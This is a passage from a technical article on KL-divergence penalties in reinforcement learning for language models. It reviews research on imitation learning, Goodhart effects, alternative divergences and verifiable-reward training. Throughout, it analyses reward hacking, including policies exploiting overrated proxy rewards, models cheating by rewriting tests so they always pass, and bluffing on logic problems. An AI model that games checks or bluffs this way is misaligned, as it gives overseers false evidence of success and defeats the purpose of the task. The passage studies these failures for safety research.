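The theorem guarantees much less. If all the models start with equal weight, its bound for this example is about $2\times10^{50}$, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than the universe has existed. The proof also assumes that the true model of the demonstrator is among the candidates, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many real settings. Choosing α requires estimating that model's initial weight, and they have no general method for doing so.

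As of the 2024 paper, nobody knew how to approximate this imitator in a large language model. An ensemble of separately trained networks could represent the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. They acknowledge that staying near human behaviour may limit how far a system can surpass people.

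Long outputs also create a practical difficulty. If the candidates' disagreement leaves 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, the imitator finishes a 200-token reply without asking only 13% of the time. At 5%, it does so about once in 28,000 replies.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that is easier to run. It combines several existing models without knowing which of them are safe. The algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and tends to accept it only if enough of the other models give it a similar probability. After R failed attempts, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where the user chooses s. For example, if three of five models each have a risk of one in a million, then with s = 3 and R = 10 the chance is at most one in 100,000,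 however unsafe the other two are.

The method abstains more often when the models overlap less. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the method makes ten attempts, it abstains about 90% of the time. Kalai and colleagues, who tested the method on artificial distributions and image generation, warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. An imitator that takes the lowest probability across an ensemble of language models would have the same problem.

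### Imitators that are too certain

Cohen and colleagues worry about an imitator that keeps too many possibilities open, but neural networks can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping too few open. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots trained with a KL penalty for departing from an imitator of expert movements. For each situation, such an imitator usually predicts a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over movements, with standard deviation σ. This σ should be large in situations unlike those in the demonstrations, but in the networks the paper studied, it collapsed towards zero.

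If the trained policy has the same σ as the imitator and its mean differs by d, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For d = 0.5, this is 0.5 nats when σ is 0.5, 50 nats when σ is 0.05, and 1,250 nats when σ is 0.01. The penalty for a discrete action grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but here the probability of a distant movement falls exponentially with 1/σ², so the penalty grows in proportion to 1/σ².

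When the imitator's mean is a poor guess, as it may be in unfamiliar situations, this overconfidence makes the penalty block better movements and pull the policy towards the guess. The gradients that adjust the policy also grow in proportion to 1/σ². To check that the variance was responsible, the researchers took an imitator whose mean reached 60% of the best possible performance and set its variance to several fixed values. With smaller variances, the KL terms and gradients exploded, and returns fell or improved more slowly.

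They repeated the comparison with a simulated hand that had to unlatch and open a door. The imitators all had the same mean, which opened the door about 80% of the time, but estimated the variance differently. With neural-network variances, the trained policies reached at most 20% success and then got worse. With a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, success approached 100%. Ensembles did not solve the problem. Neither did setting a minimum variance, because a constant minimum is the same in familiar and unfamiliar situations. The Gaussian process was slower, taking 47 seconds per round of training instead of 12 on a simulated running task with 15,000 data points.

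An imitator can also exclude an action that the demonstrator sometimes takes. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) analyses plain imitation in problems where one can count how often the demonstrator took each action in each situation. The imitator copies those frequencies, so it gives zero probability to any action that never appeared in the demonstrations. If the archivist copies the slur for 1% of requests of a certain kind, there is a 61% chance that 50 recorded requests of that kind contain no example. A KL penalty towards that imitator then forbids the slur permanently, even where it is the best reply. A language model would normally give the slur a tiny probability rather than zero.

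The paper proves that this can prevent later training from succeeding. In some problems, with fewer than 1/(20x) demonstrations, the probability is at least 1/2 that every policy limited to the imitator's actions falls short of the demonstrator's expected reward by more than x. Adding uniform random noise restores the missing actions, but when the dataset is large, noise weak enough to preserve performance gives them very little probability.

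Wagenmaker and colleagues instead mix the plain imitator with a Bayesian average over possible demonstrators. If the demonstrator has been in a situation n times and has taken action a on $n_a$ of them, and there are A possible actions, this average gives the action a probability of

$$\frac{n_a+1}{n+A}.$$

In the archivist example, with two possible replies and no slur in 50 requests, the slur gets a probability of 1/52, or about 1.9%. The paper proves that the mixture keeps the plain imitator's performance guarantee and covers the demonstrator's actions nearly as well as any method with that guarantee can.

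For robots, the researchers estimated the uncertainty with an ensemble and added matching noise to the recorded movements before training the imitator. On 16 simulated household tasks, the plain and Bayesian imitators succeeded 22% and 24% of the time, respectively, before any reward-based improvement. After 2,000 practice attempts, using a value estimate to choose among sampled actions, they succeeded 36% and 63% of the time. On a real robot arm, with 100 practice attempts, the Bayesian version picked up a banana in 16 of 20 trials and put corn in a pot in 13 of 20, compared with 10 and 5 for plain imitation.

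Cohen and colleagues worry about this same Bayesian breadth. The formula gives the slur a probability of 1.9% whether the archivist would use it once in a hundred requests or never, because 50 requests without a slur fit both cases well. In the robot tasks, the extra actions were useful because the reward measured whether the task had succeeded, so training could discard the bad ones. If the reward favours something harmful that the archivist would never do, the same 1.9% lets the learned policy do it with a KL divergence of only about 4 nats from the reference policy. More demonstrations of the same kind of request would lower ε only in inverse proportion to their number, and they would not help in a new situation.

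### The debate over closeness to a known base

Writers on the forum LessWrong have debated how much safety a language model gains from staying close to a known base model. The post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* starts with a thought experiment about a device that produces whatever outcome its owner requests. When asked to get the owner's mother out of a burning building, the device blows up the building and throws her clear. According to the post, failures of this kind were common in the game-playing programs of the 2010s but are uncommon in language models.

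The post reviews training methods introduced between 1983 and 2024 and finds a trend towards limiting how much each update changes the probabilities of actions. A model trained this way should rarely try an extreme solution unless it has already succeeded with something similar. The post claims only that such failures become less likely, and adds that limiting changes in *outcomes* would be better than limiting changes in actions.

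A reply argues that the penalty works mostly at the level of sentences. It keeps the text from turning into gibberish but does little to restrain long-term plans. A model can still exploit a flaw in its reward, and it will write "long beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion" is to do so.

The post's argument has a gap because some of the methods it reviews limit only how much a policy changes in a single update. Many small updates can move a policy far from the base model unless a penalty also ties it to a fixed reference. Cohen and colleagues' experiment gives some support to both sides. The smaller budget did restrain the agents, since the judge preferred the 10-nat teachers to the 20-nat ones 82% of the time. But the silent teacher is an example of the change of plan the reply describes, which uses a lot of the budget at the start and almost none afterwards.

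The penalty for a plan therefore depends on how many of its steps are improbable under the reference policy, given what came before. If a harmful plan begins with a sentence that has a reference probability of one in 10,000 and every later step has a reference probability close to one, the penalty for always choosing that plan is about 9.2 nats, however long the plan is. With ten such improbable steps, the penalty is about 92 nats.

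## Rewards that are wrong about the disfavoured action

The only-when-optimal guarantee applies to the reward that training maximises. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they use a *proxy reward*, such as the score from a model of human preferences. The proxy may differ from the *true reward*, which is the value the designers would place on the result. If the proxy reward for the disfavoured action is too high, a policy can satisfy the guarantee and still take the action the designers wanted to avoid.

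Suppose someone asks the historian's model for a short summary of the old letter. A plain summary has a true reward of 0.6, and one that repeats the slur has a true reward of 0. The reward model has learned to give higher scores to replies that stay close to the source, so it gives the slur summary 0.9 and the plain one the correct 0.6. With ε of one in a million and β = 0.01, the odds formula gives odds of about ten million to one in favour of the slur summary. This doesn't contradict any theorem, because the slur summary has the highest proxy reward.

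If the proxy overrates the disfavoured action by e, and the action's true reward is d below the alternative's, the policy prefers it when

$$e>d+\beta\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

At β = 0.05 the right-hand side is 1.29, so an error of 0.9 does little harm. As β goes to zero, the right-hand side falls to 0.6, below the error. The proof of the guarantee relies on the penalty vanishing, but this also removes the margin that protects against errors in the reward.

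### Extreme errors at almost no cost

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when errors in the reward can be very large. It defines the proxy reward U as the true reward V plus an error X, and considers how these vary across responses from the reference policy.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, for every s > 0,

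$$e^{sx}\,P(U>x)\to\infty\quad\text{as }x\to\infty.$$

Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, as normal and exponential distributions are. Power laws, for example those where the probability of exceeding x falls like 1/x³, are heavy-tailed.

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite average, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. The proof constructs one:

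1. Choose a threshold t and a number c smaller than t.
2. Raise the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, keeping their proportions relative to each other. Scale down the rest to make room.
3. The responses above the threshold now contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average reward.
4. By the two-option formula, the divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(1/P(U>t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

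The table shows the divergence for c = 10 when P(U>t) is 1/t³, and when it is $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold t | Probability of scoring above t after the change | KL, power-law tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Under the power law, a policy can gain 10 units of reward with almost no divergence from the reference if, once in 100,000 responses, it takes a vastly overrated action whose reference probability is $10^{-18}$. Making an action rarer in the reference does not help if even rarer actions have proportionally larger reward errors.

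Kwa and colleagues show that a language model can implement this construction, because its token probabilities can reproduce any distribution over complete responses. They also prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference earns almost the same true reward as the reference. The policy therefore gets a very high proxy reward but is only about as good as the model before training. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

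For a heavy-tailed proxy, the formula for the optimal policy also fails. The sum Z is the average of $e^{U/\beta}$ under the reference policy, which is infinite for every β, so no policy maximises the objective.

The paper does not prove that training would find these low-divergence policies. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might leave room for real improvement. They are more pessimistic about a fixed limit on the divergence, because under such a limit a policy that already earns a large reward from rare, extreme errors can gain more by making those errors more severe than by improving its ordinary responses.

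### Light tails and independent errors

The contrasting theorem says that if V and X are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. Independence matters because the factor in the optimal policy then splits in two:

$$e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

The policy favours high true reward just as strongly as if there were no error. Suppose the true reward V and the error X are normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. At β = 1, the optimal policy raises the average true reward by 1 and the average error by 4, so four fifths of the apparent improvement is error. Halving β doubles both increases. This argument holds only if Z is finite at every β, as it is for normal distributions. With an exponential tail, Z becomes infinite once β is small enough.

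Some weaker conditions are not sufficient, even though they appear to be. In the paper's counterexample, the true reward V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero when V is outside the range −1 to 1, and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 when V is inside it, so the proxy is correct on average at every level of true reward. But the highest scores come from mediocre responses with large errors, and as β goes to zero, the optimal policy's average true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. The paper gives the limit as 0 for a different method, which selects responses above a rising score threshold instead of applying a KL penalty, but the limit is 1 under that method too.

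To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and gave Starling another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama text. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

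Random samples give little information about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, but Llama's probability of writing it is about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

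These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and the models are old. The condition that errors are independent of quality is more doubtful. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising hard against small reward models lowers true quality, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because the errors depend on quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain RLHF's success.

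A designer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by limiting the proxy to a fixed range, but this can introduce other errors. For example, if clipping gives a trading program the same reward for a large loss as for a huge one, the program has no incentive to prefer the smaller loss.

### Good agreement on ordinary behaviour

A proxy can also be accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong about one rare action. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this possibility. In the paper, a reward is a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

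One example is a traffic simulator in which a program controls some of the cars. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary human driving, the two are positively correlated. A program that maximises average speed blocks the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

The definition allows very large errors about a disfavoured action. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and the proxy matches it except that it overrates the slur by 100. If the reference policy writes the slur once in a million replies, the error adds only 0.01 to the proxy's variance. The correlation between the two rewards is still 0.995, and almost any test on ordinary replies would miss the error.

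### Why chi-squared charges more

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the *chi-squared divergence*. It is the average, over actions drawn from the trained policy, of the ratio of trained to reference probability, minus one:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a\pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}-1\right).$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If a policy always plays an action that has probability ε of one in a million under the reference policy, the ratio is a million, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is 999,999. The recommended penalty uses the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is about 1,000.

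The square root comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. When a policy moves away from the reference, the average of any quantity can change by at most its standard deviation under the reference times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Apply this to the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, whose standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where σ is the proxy's standard deviation. If a policy's gain in proxy reward exceeds

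$$\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2},$$

then its true reward must be higher than the reference's. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore use this expression as the penalty.

In the slur example, $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.1, so the penalty for always writing the slur is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, which exactly cancels the overrating.

A KL penalty would need β = 7.2 to penalise the disfavoured action as heavily as the square root of chi-squared does, and it would then block ordinary improvements. For example, a policy that shifts a normal distribution of rewards up by one standard deviation, a gain of 1, has a divergence of 0.5 nats of KL, or 1.7 of chi-squared. The KL penalty is 3.6, which exceeds the gain, while the penalty with the square root of chi-squared is 0.13.

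The chi-squared penalty is just as high when the slur is the right reply. In this example, always writing the slur scores worse than following the reference unless the slur's proxy advantage exceeds 100 standard deviations. To protect against a mistaken reward, the designer gives up much of the assurance that the policy will take the action when it is optimal.

Chi-squared also helps with heavy tails. In the power-law example, the policy with a threshold of 1,000 has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study Rényi divergences, which approach KL at order 1 and equal ln(1 + χ²) at order 2. They prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 bounds the average reward for a class of heavy-tailed rewards, while limiting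 KL does not. In their experiments, higher-order penalties kept the proxy reward closer to a more reliable reward than a KL penalty did. The order-2 bound requires the reward to have finite variance under the reference, so it can fail for the heaviest power laws.

### Counting the situations a policy reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues also replace the usual penalty, which compares the policies' action probabilities in each state, with one that compares their *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted.

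Suppose a robot starts beside a door that locks behind it, and the reference policy goes through with a probability of 1%. A trained policy always goes through, then copies the reference for the other 999 steps. The action penalty is 4.6 nats on the first step and zero afterwards, an average of 0.005 nats per step. But the trained policy spends nearly all its time in a room where the reference spends 1% of its time, so the KL divergence between their occupancy measures, ignoring the discount, is about 4.6 nats, a thousand times the per-step average.

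A series of small changes can have a similar effect. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step has similar action probabilities, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to guarantee a lower bound on true reward. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent because the policy does not affect which prompts it receives.

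Occupancy measures are hard to calculate directly, so the researchers train a second network to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference's, and use its output to estimate the ratio of the two occupancy measures.

They compared the penalties in five environments: traffic, glucose, a pandemic simulator, RLHF, and a grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The pandemic proxy omits the political damage from lockdowns. In RLHF, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one is the true reward. The tomato proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

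| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, χ² | Occupancy, KL | Occupancy, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
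| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty. The choice between penalising actions and penalising occupancy mattered most for glucose, where the action penalties did slightly worse than the reference and the occupancy penalties closed most of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward (−43.4). The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less, except in the tomato environment. For RLHF, the difference of 0.13 between KL and chi-squared is smaller than the spread between the KL runs.

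These results use the best penalty weight in each case, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. A designer with only a proxy reward could not choose the weight this way. But chi-squared and occupancy penalties tended to work over a wider range of weights, which would make it easier to guess a good one.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) takes the correlation condition further by training the policy against an adversary that may choose any true reward with correlation r to the proxy. The best response again involves a chi-squared penalty, but it weights the penalty differently and subtracts the part of the divergence that the proxy explains. In five environments, the resulting policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The correlation does not constrain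 the true reward of actions with a reference probability of exactly zero, so the adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low.

### KL as protection against an adversary

The KL penalty has an adversarial interpretation too. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, consider an adversary who subtracts an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action, where a negative amount is an increase. The adversary may choose any alteration that satisfies

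$$\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}\le 1.$$

They prove that a policy's score on the KL-regularised objective equals its expected reward under the worst of these alterations. The optimal policy is therefore the one that does best against this adversary. The worst alteration for a policy π is

$$\Delta(a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)},$$

so the adversary takes reward from the actions whose probability the policy has raised and adds it to the others.

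In the earlier choice, the slur reply has a proxy reward of 1 and the plain reply 0, with β = 0.05 and ε of one in a million. The optimal policy writes the slur 99.8% of the time, and its soft value is 0.309. The adversary hurts this policy most by lowering the slur's reward by 0.691 and raising the plain reply's by 0.309. Both replies then have a reward of 0.309, so the policy cannot increase its reward by switching between them.

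The constraint stops the adversary from lowering some rewards without raising others. An error that affects only the slur therefore lies outside the set, but the guarantee still holds in a weaker form. For any error Δ, subtracting the constant

$$k=\beta\ln\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\beta}$$

from every Δ(a) brings it into the set, so the policy's true reward is at least its regularised score minus k. The table applies this to the example, assuming that the proxy is right about the plain reply.

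| Overrating of the slur | Reduction k | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.308 | 0.499 |
| 0.69 | 0.034 | 0.275 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 0.309 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 1.309 | −1.000 | −0.998 |

Errors up to about β ln(1/ε), which is 0.69 here, barely weaken the guarantee. Beyond that, each extra unit of error lowers the guarantee by one unit. The adversary cannot lower an action's reward by more than β ln(1/ε), even if it raises the rewards of all the other actions.

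This limit grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks, so the KL penalty protects most against errors about the rarest actions, but the protection increases slowly. The error of 100 standard deviations that is compatible with a correlation of 0.995 would require β above 7.2. If the overrating is heavy-tailed, the sum in the constraint is infinite, so no β is large enough.

### Is a larger β enough?

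A larger β widens the adversary's set, but several experiments from 2026 suggest that a heavier penalty is often not enough to compensate for an unreliable proxy.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from another language model. The researchers tried no KL penalty and weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All the policies ended up with similar reward hacking, according to a stronger judge used for evaluation.

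Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. A small reward model supplied the training reward, and a larger one stood in for the true reward. They measured the win rate, which is how often the larger model preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, they tried six values of β from 0 to 0.2 and kept 0.01, which gave the best final win rate. The win rate was 15.7% before reinforcement learning, rose to 55.8% during training, and fell to 21.0% by the end. Larger values of β kept the policy closer to the reference but limited how much it could improve.

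Their alternative weights each summary by the reliability of its reward. For each prompt, the model writes eight summaries, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. Ono and colleagues calculate the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would move a summary's score to the other side of the average. If a tiny change is enough, the summary gets little or even negative weight. With this method and the same β, the final win rate was 60.0%.

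They argue that the KL penalty controls how far a policy moves, while their method controls the direction. The penalty penalises a rare summary equally whether the reward model has overrated it or it is really better. But their method did not replace the penalty, since at β = 0.001 the true reward collapsed with or without the method. The benefit also varied between models. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the final win rates were 66.9% for the KL baseline and 66.0% for the new method. On the Pythia model, stopping training at the right moment would have recovered most of the gain, though a designer would need a reliable measure of quality to know when to stop.

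The direction of the reward matters most when a checker makes mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* analyses training with a checker that sometimes passes wrong answers and fails correct ones. With a KL penalty, the probability of a wrong answer settles at a single value. If the checker passes wrong answers more often than correct ones, this value is higher than the probability under the reference policy for every β, though a heavier penalty brings the two closer.

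In the paper's experiments, which used no KL penalty, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters solved about 12.8% of a set of programming problems before training. It solved 20.8% after training with a perfect checker, but only 0.16% after training with a checker that passed 60% of wrong answers and 50% of correct ones.

The second checker gives wrong answers an average reward 0.1 higher than correct ones. By the formula for the optimal policy, this multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. On a problem where the reference is right 12.8% of the time, the optimal policy is right 5.1% of the time at β = 0.1 and 11.7% at β = 1. Strengthening the penalty by raising β can at best return the policy to the reference, which undoes the training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) likewise concludes that the penalty limits the size of the change but not its direction.

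A heavier penalty can do harm when training is going well. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was reducing the share of wrong answers among those the checker accepted. Raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Accepted answers all get the same reward, so the penalty keeps the odds between them the same as in the reference policy. This helps only if the reference's mix of right and wrong accepted answers is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

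*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge and recommends correcting the reward instead. Another option is to steer training towards policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly, because under some assumptions the proxy reward is more accurate for these policies. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this method did better than a KL penalty in most settings, with the largest advantage when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference policy did slightly better.

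## Language models trained on right-or-wrong answers

A computer can check some kinds of answers. For example, it can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a program against its tests. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a checker gives each response a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

All passing responses therefore get the same score, including any that cheat, for example by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. Cheating can spread here even though no cheating response scores higher than an honest correct one, whereas in the last section the proxy reward rated the disfavoured action above the alternatives.

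All policies that always answer correctly earn the same reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that there are infinitely many such policies, and that one that repeats a single correct answer scores as well as one that uses every correct answer. Among these policies, a KL penalty favors the one closest to the reference policy.

### Conditioning on success

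Suppose the reference passes with probability q on some problem. The optimal policy then passes with probability

$$\frac{q\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-q+q\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

As β goes to zero, the policy's probability of passing approaches one, and the passing responses keep the relative probabilities they have under the reference. The limit is the reference *conditioned on passing*, the distribution you get by drawing responses from the reference and throwing away the failures. Dymetman shows that, of all policies that always pass, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference, ln(1/q) nats.

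The β needed for a given pass rate depends on how often the reference solves the problem. According to Dymetman, a pass rate of 90% requires a β of 0.45 if the reference passes half the time and 0.23 if it passes 10% of the time. With β = 0.23, a problem that the reference solves once in 10,000 attempts would reach a pass rate of only about 0.8%.

### Rare correct answers stay rare

Responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues tested how this affects variety by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a random number, either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. With penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the two numbers. In most runs this was 1, which the starting model already favoured.

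Under the formula, the optimal policy would have kept the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, but these runs changed it. A designer therefore cannot count on training to preserve the reference odds exactly.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the reward to cancel the reference's preferences among good answers. This restored the variety, and many of the adjusted runs produced 1s and 2s about equally often while still learning the format. In a chat test, the model trained with this method scored 1.45 on a reward model that it had not trained on, compared with 1.28 and 1.32 for two standard methods, with a margin of error of about 0.1 on each score. In one drug-design task, the method found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules instead of 6,569, with about the same structural variety.

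*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, attributes the loss of variety to the objective itself, whichever algorithm optimises it. This is again an advantage for a designer who wants to discourage cheating, because if the reference cheats once for every 500 honest successes, so does the optimal policy. With the reward adjustment, the share of cheating would instead depend on how many ways there are to cheat.

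As with the slur, a small reward advantage can undo this protection. At β = 0.001, a bonus of 0.01 for short responses would raise cheating from 0.2% to 98% of passing responses if only the cheating ones were short enough to earn it.

### Hard problems

Even an exact tie gives little protection when honest successes are rare. Suppose the reference attempts an honest solution 99.9% of the time and cheats the other 0.1%, and cheating always passes. If honest attempts pass with probability s, the share of cheating in the conditioned reference is

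$$\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.999\,s}.$$

| Honest attempts that pass | Cheating share after conditioning on success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 91% |

After conditioning on passing, the share of responses that cheat depends on how likely cheating was relative to honest success, which is rare on hard problems. To keep cheating to 1% of passing responses, the reference policy's probability of cheating has to be about a hundredth of the honest pass rate s. That is one in 10,000 when honest attempts pass 1% of the time, and one in a million when they pass 0.01% of the time.

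A heavier penalty makes more responses fail without changing the share of passing responses that cheat. On the hardest problem in the table, with β = 0.2, 86% of the optimal policy's responses fail, 13% cheat and 1% solve the problem honestly.

The formula can underestimate cheating when it uses a model's average success rate, because the conditioning happens separately for each prompt. Suppose honest attempts pass 50% of the time on half the problems and 0.01% of the time on the rest. Putting the average of 25% into the formula gives a cheating share of 0.4%, but the true average share is 46%.

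### Why training may miss the target

Dymetman gives two reasons why real training may not reach the conditioned reference. First, the model may be unable to represent it. To match it, the model would have to compute, at each token, how likely each continuation is to pass the checker. For some simple checkers, no model of the usual kind can do this.

When the model cannot represent the target policy, the objective ranks the policies it can represent. The difference in score between two policies is the difference in their pass rates minus β times the difference in their KL divergences. With a small β, a slightly higher pass rate outweighs almost any loss of variety. Dymetman gives an example with five possible responses, three of which pass. One policy passes 93% of the time and stays close to the conditioned reference. Another passes 98% of the time but gives a single response 88% of the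 probability. The second policy scores higher when β is below about 0.064.

Dymetman also trained a tiny model that generates three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passed if its first and last tokens matched, but each token after the first depended only on the one before it. At β = 0.2, the model gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat one token, whereas the conditioned reference gives about 49% to the other six passing sequences. At β = 0.1, the model gave 97% to 000 alone. The same model could have come much closer to the conditioned reference, but only by generating passing sequences much less often.

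The second reason is that training may get stuck. When Dymetman let the model see both earlier tokens, the model could represent the conditioned reference exactly, but training with a small β still collapsed. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

In the tiny model, the surviving sequences followed a simple rule that worked with limited information. Cheating can also have this advantage because the same few lines of code can disable the tests for any problem, whereas each problem needs its own honest solution. A model of limited ability may therefore cheat more than the conditioned reference would.

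### Responses and strategies

Take the extreme case of a model that cannot improve its honest attempts at all and can only choose whether to make one. An honest attempt has an average reward of s, and cheating has a reward of 1. The choice is now between two *strategies* with a reward gap of 1 − s, and the two-action formula from earlier gives the odds of cheating:

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999}\;e^{(1-s)/\beta}.$$

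The table compares this model with one that can match the optimal policy over full responses.

| Honest attempts that pass | Cheating, full responses, β = 0.01 | Cheating, strategies only, β = 0.1 | Cheating, strategies only, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 96% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 13% | 100% |
| 1% | 9% | 95% | 100% |

When the model chooses among full responses, a cheating response only ties with an honest one that succeeds. But when the model chooses only a strategy, cheating is the single best choice whenever honest attempts sometimes fail, so the only-when-optimal guarantee allows it. As β goes to zero, the strategy-only model always cheats, even on problems it could solve honestly 99% of the time.

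Real models fall between these extremes, because training also improves their honest attempts. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies the competition between honest attempts and bluffing on logic problems. If honest attempts succeed with probability p, their average reward is higher than a bluff's only if the reward for an honest success is more than 1/p times the reward for a bluff. The paper reports that models stopped answering honestly near this ratio, with p measured before training.

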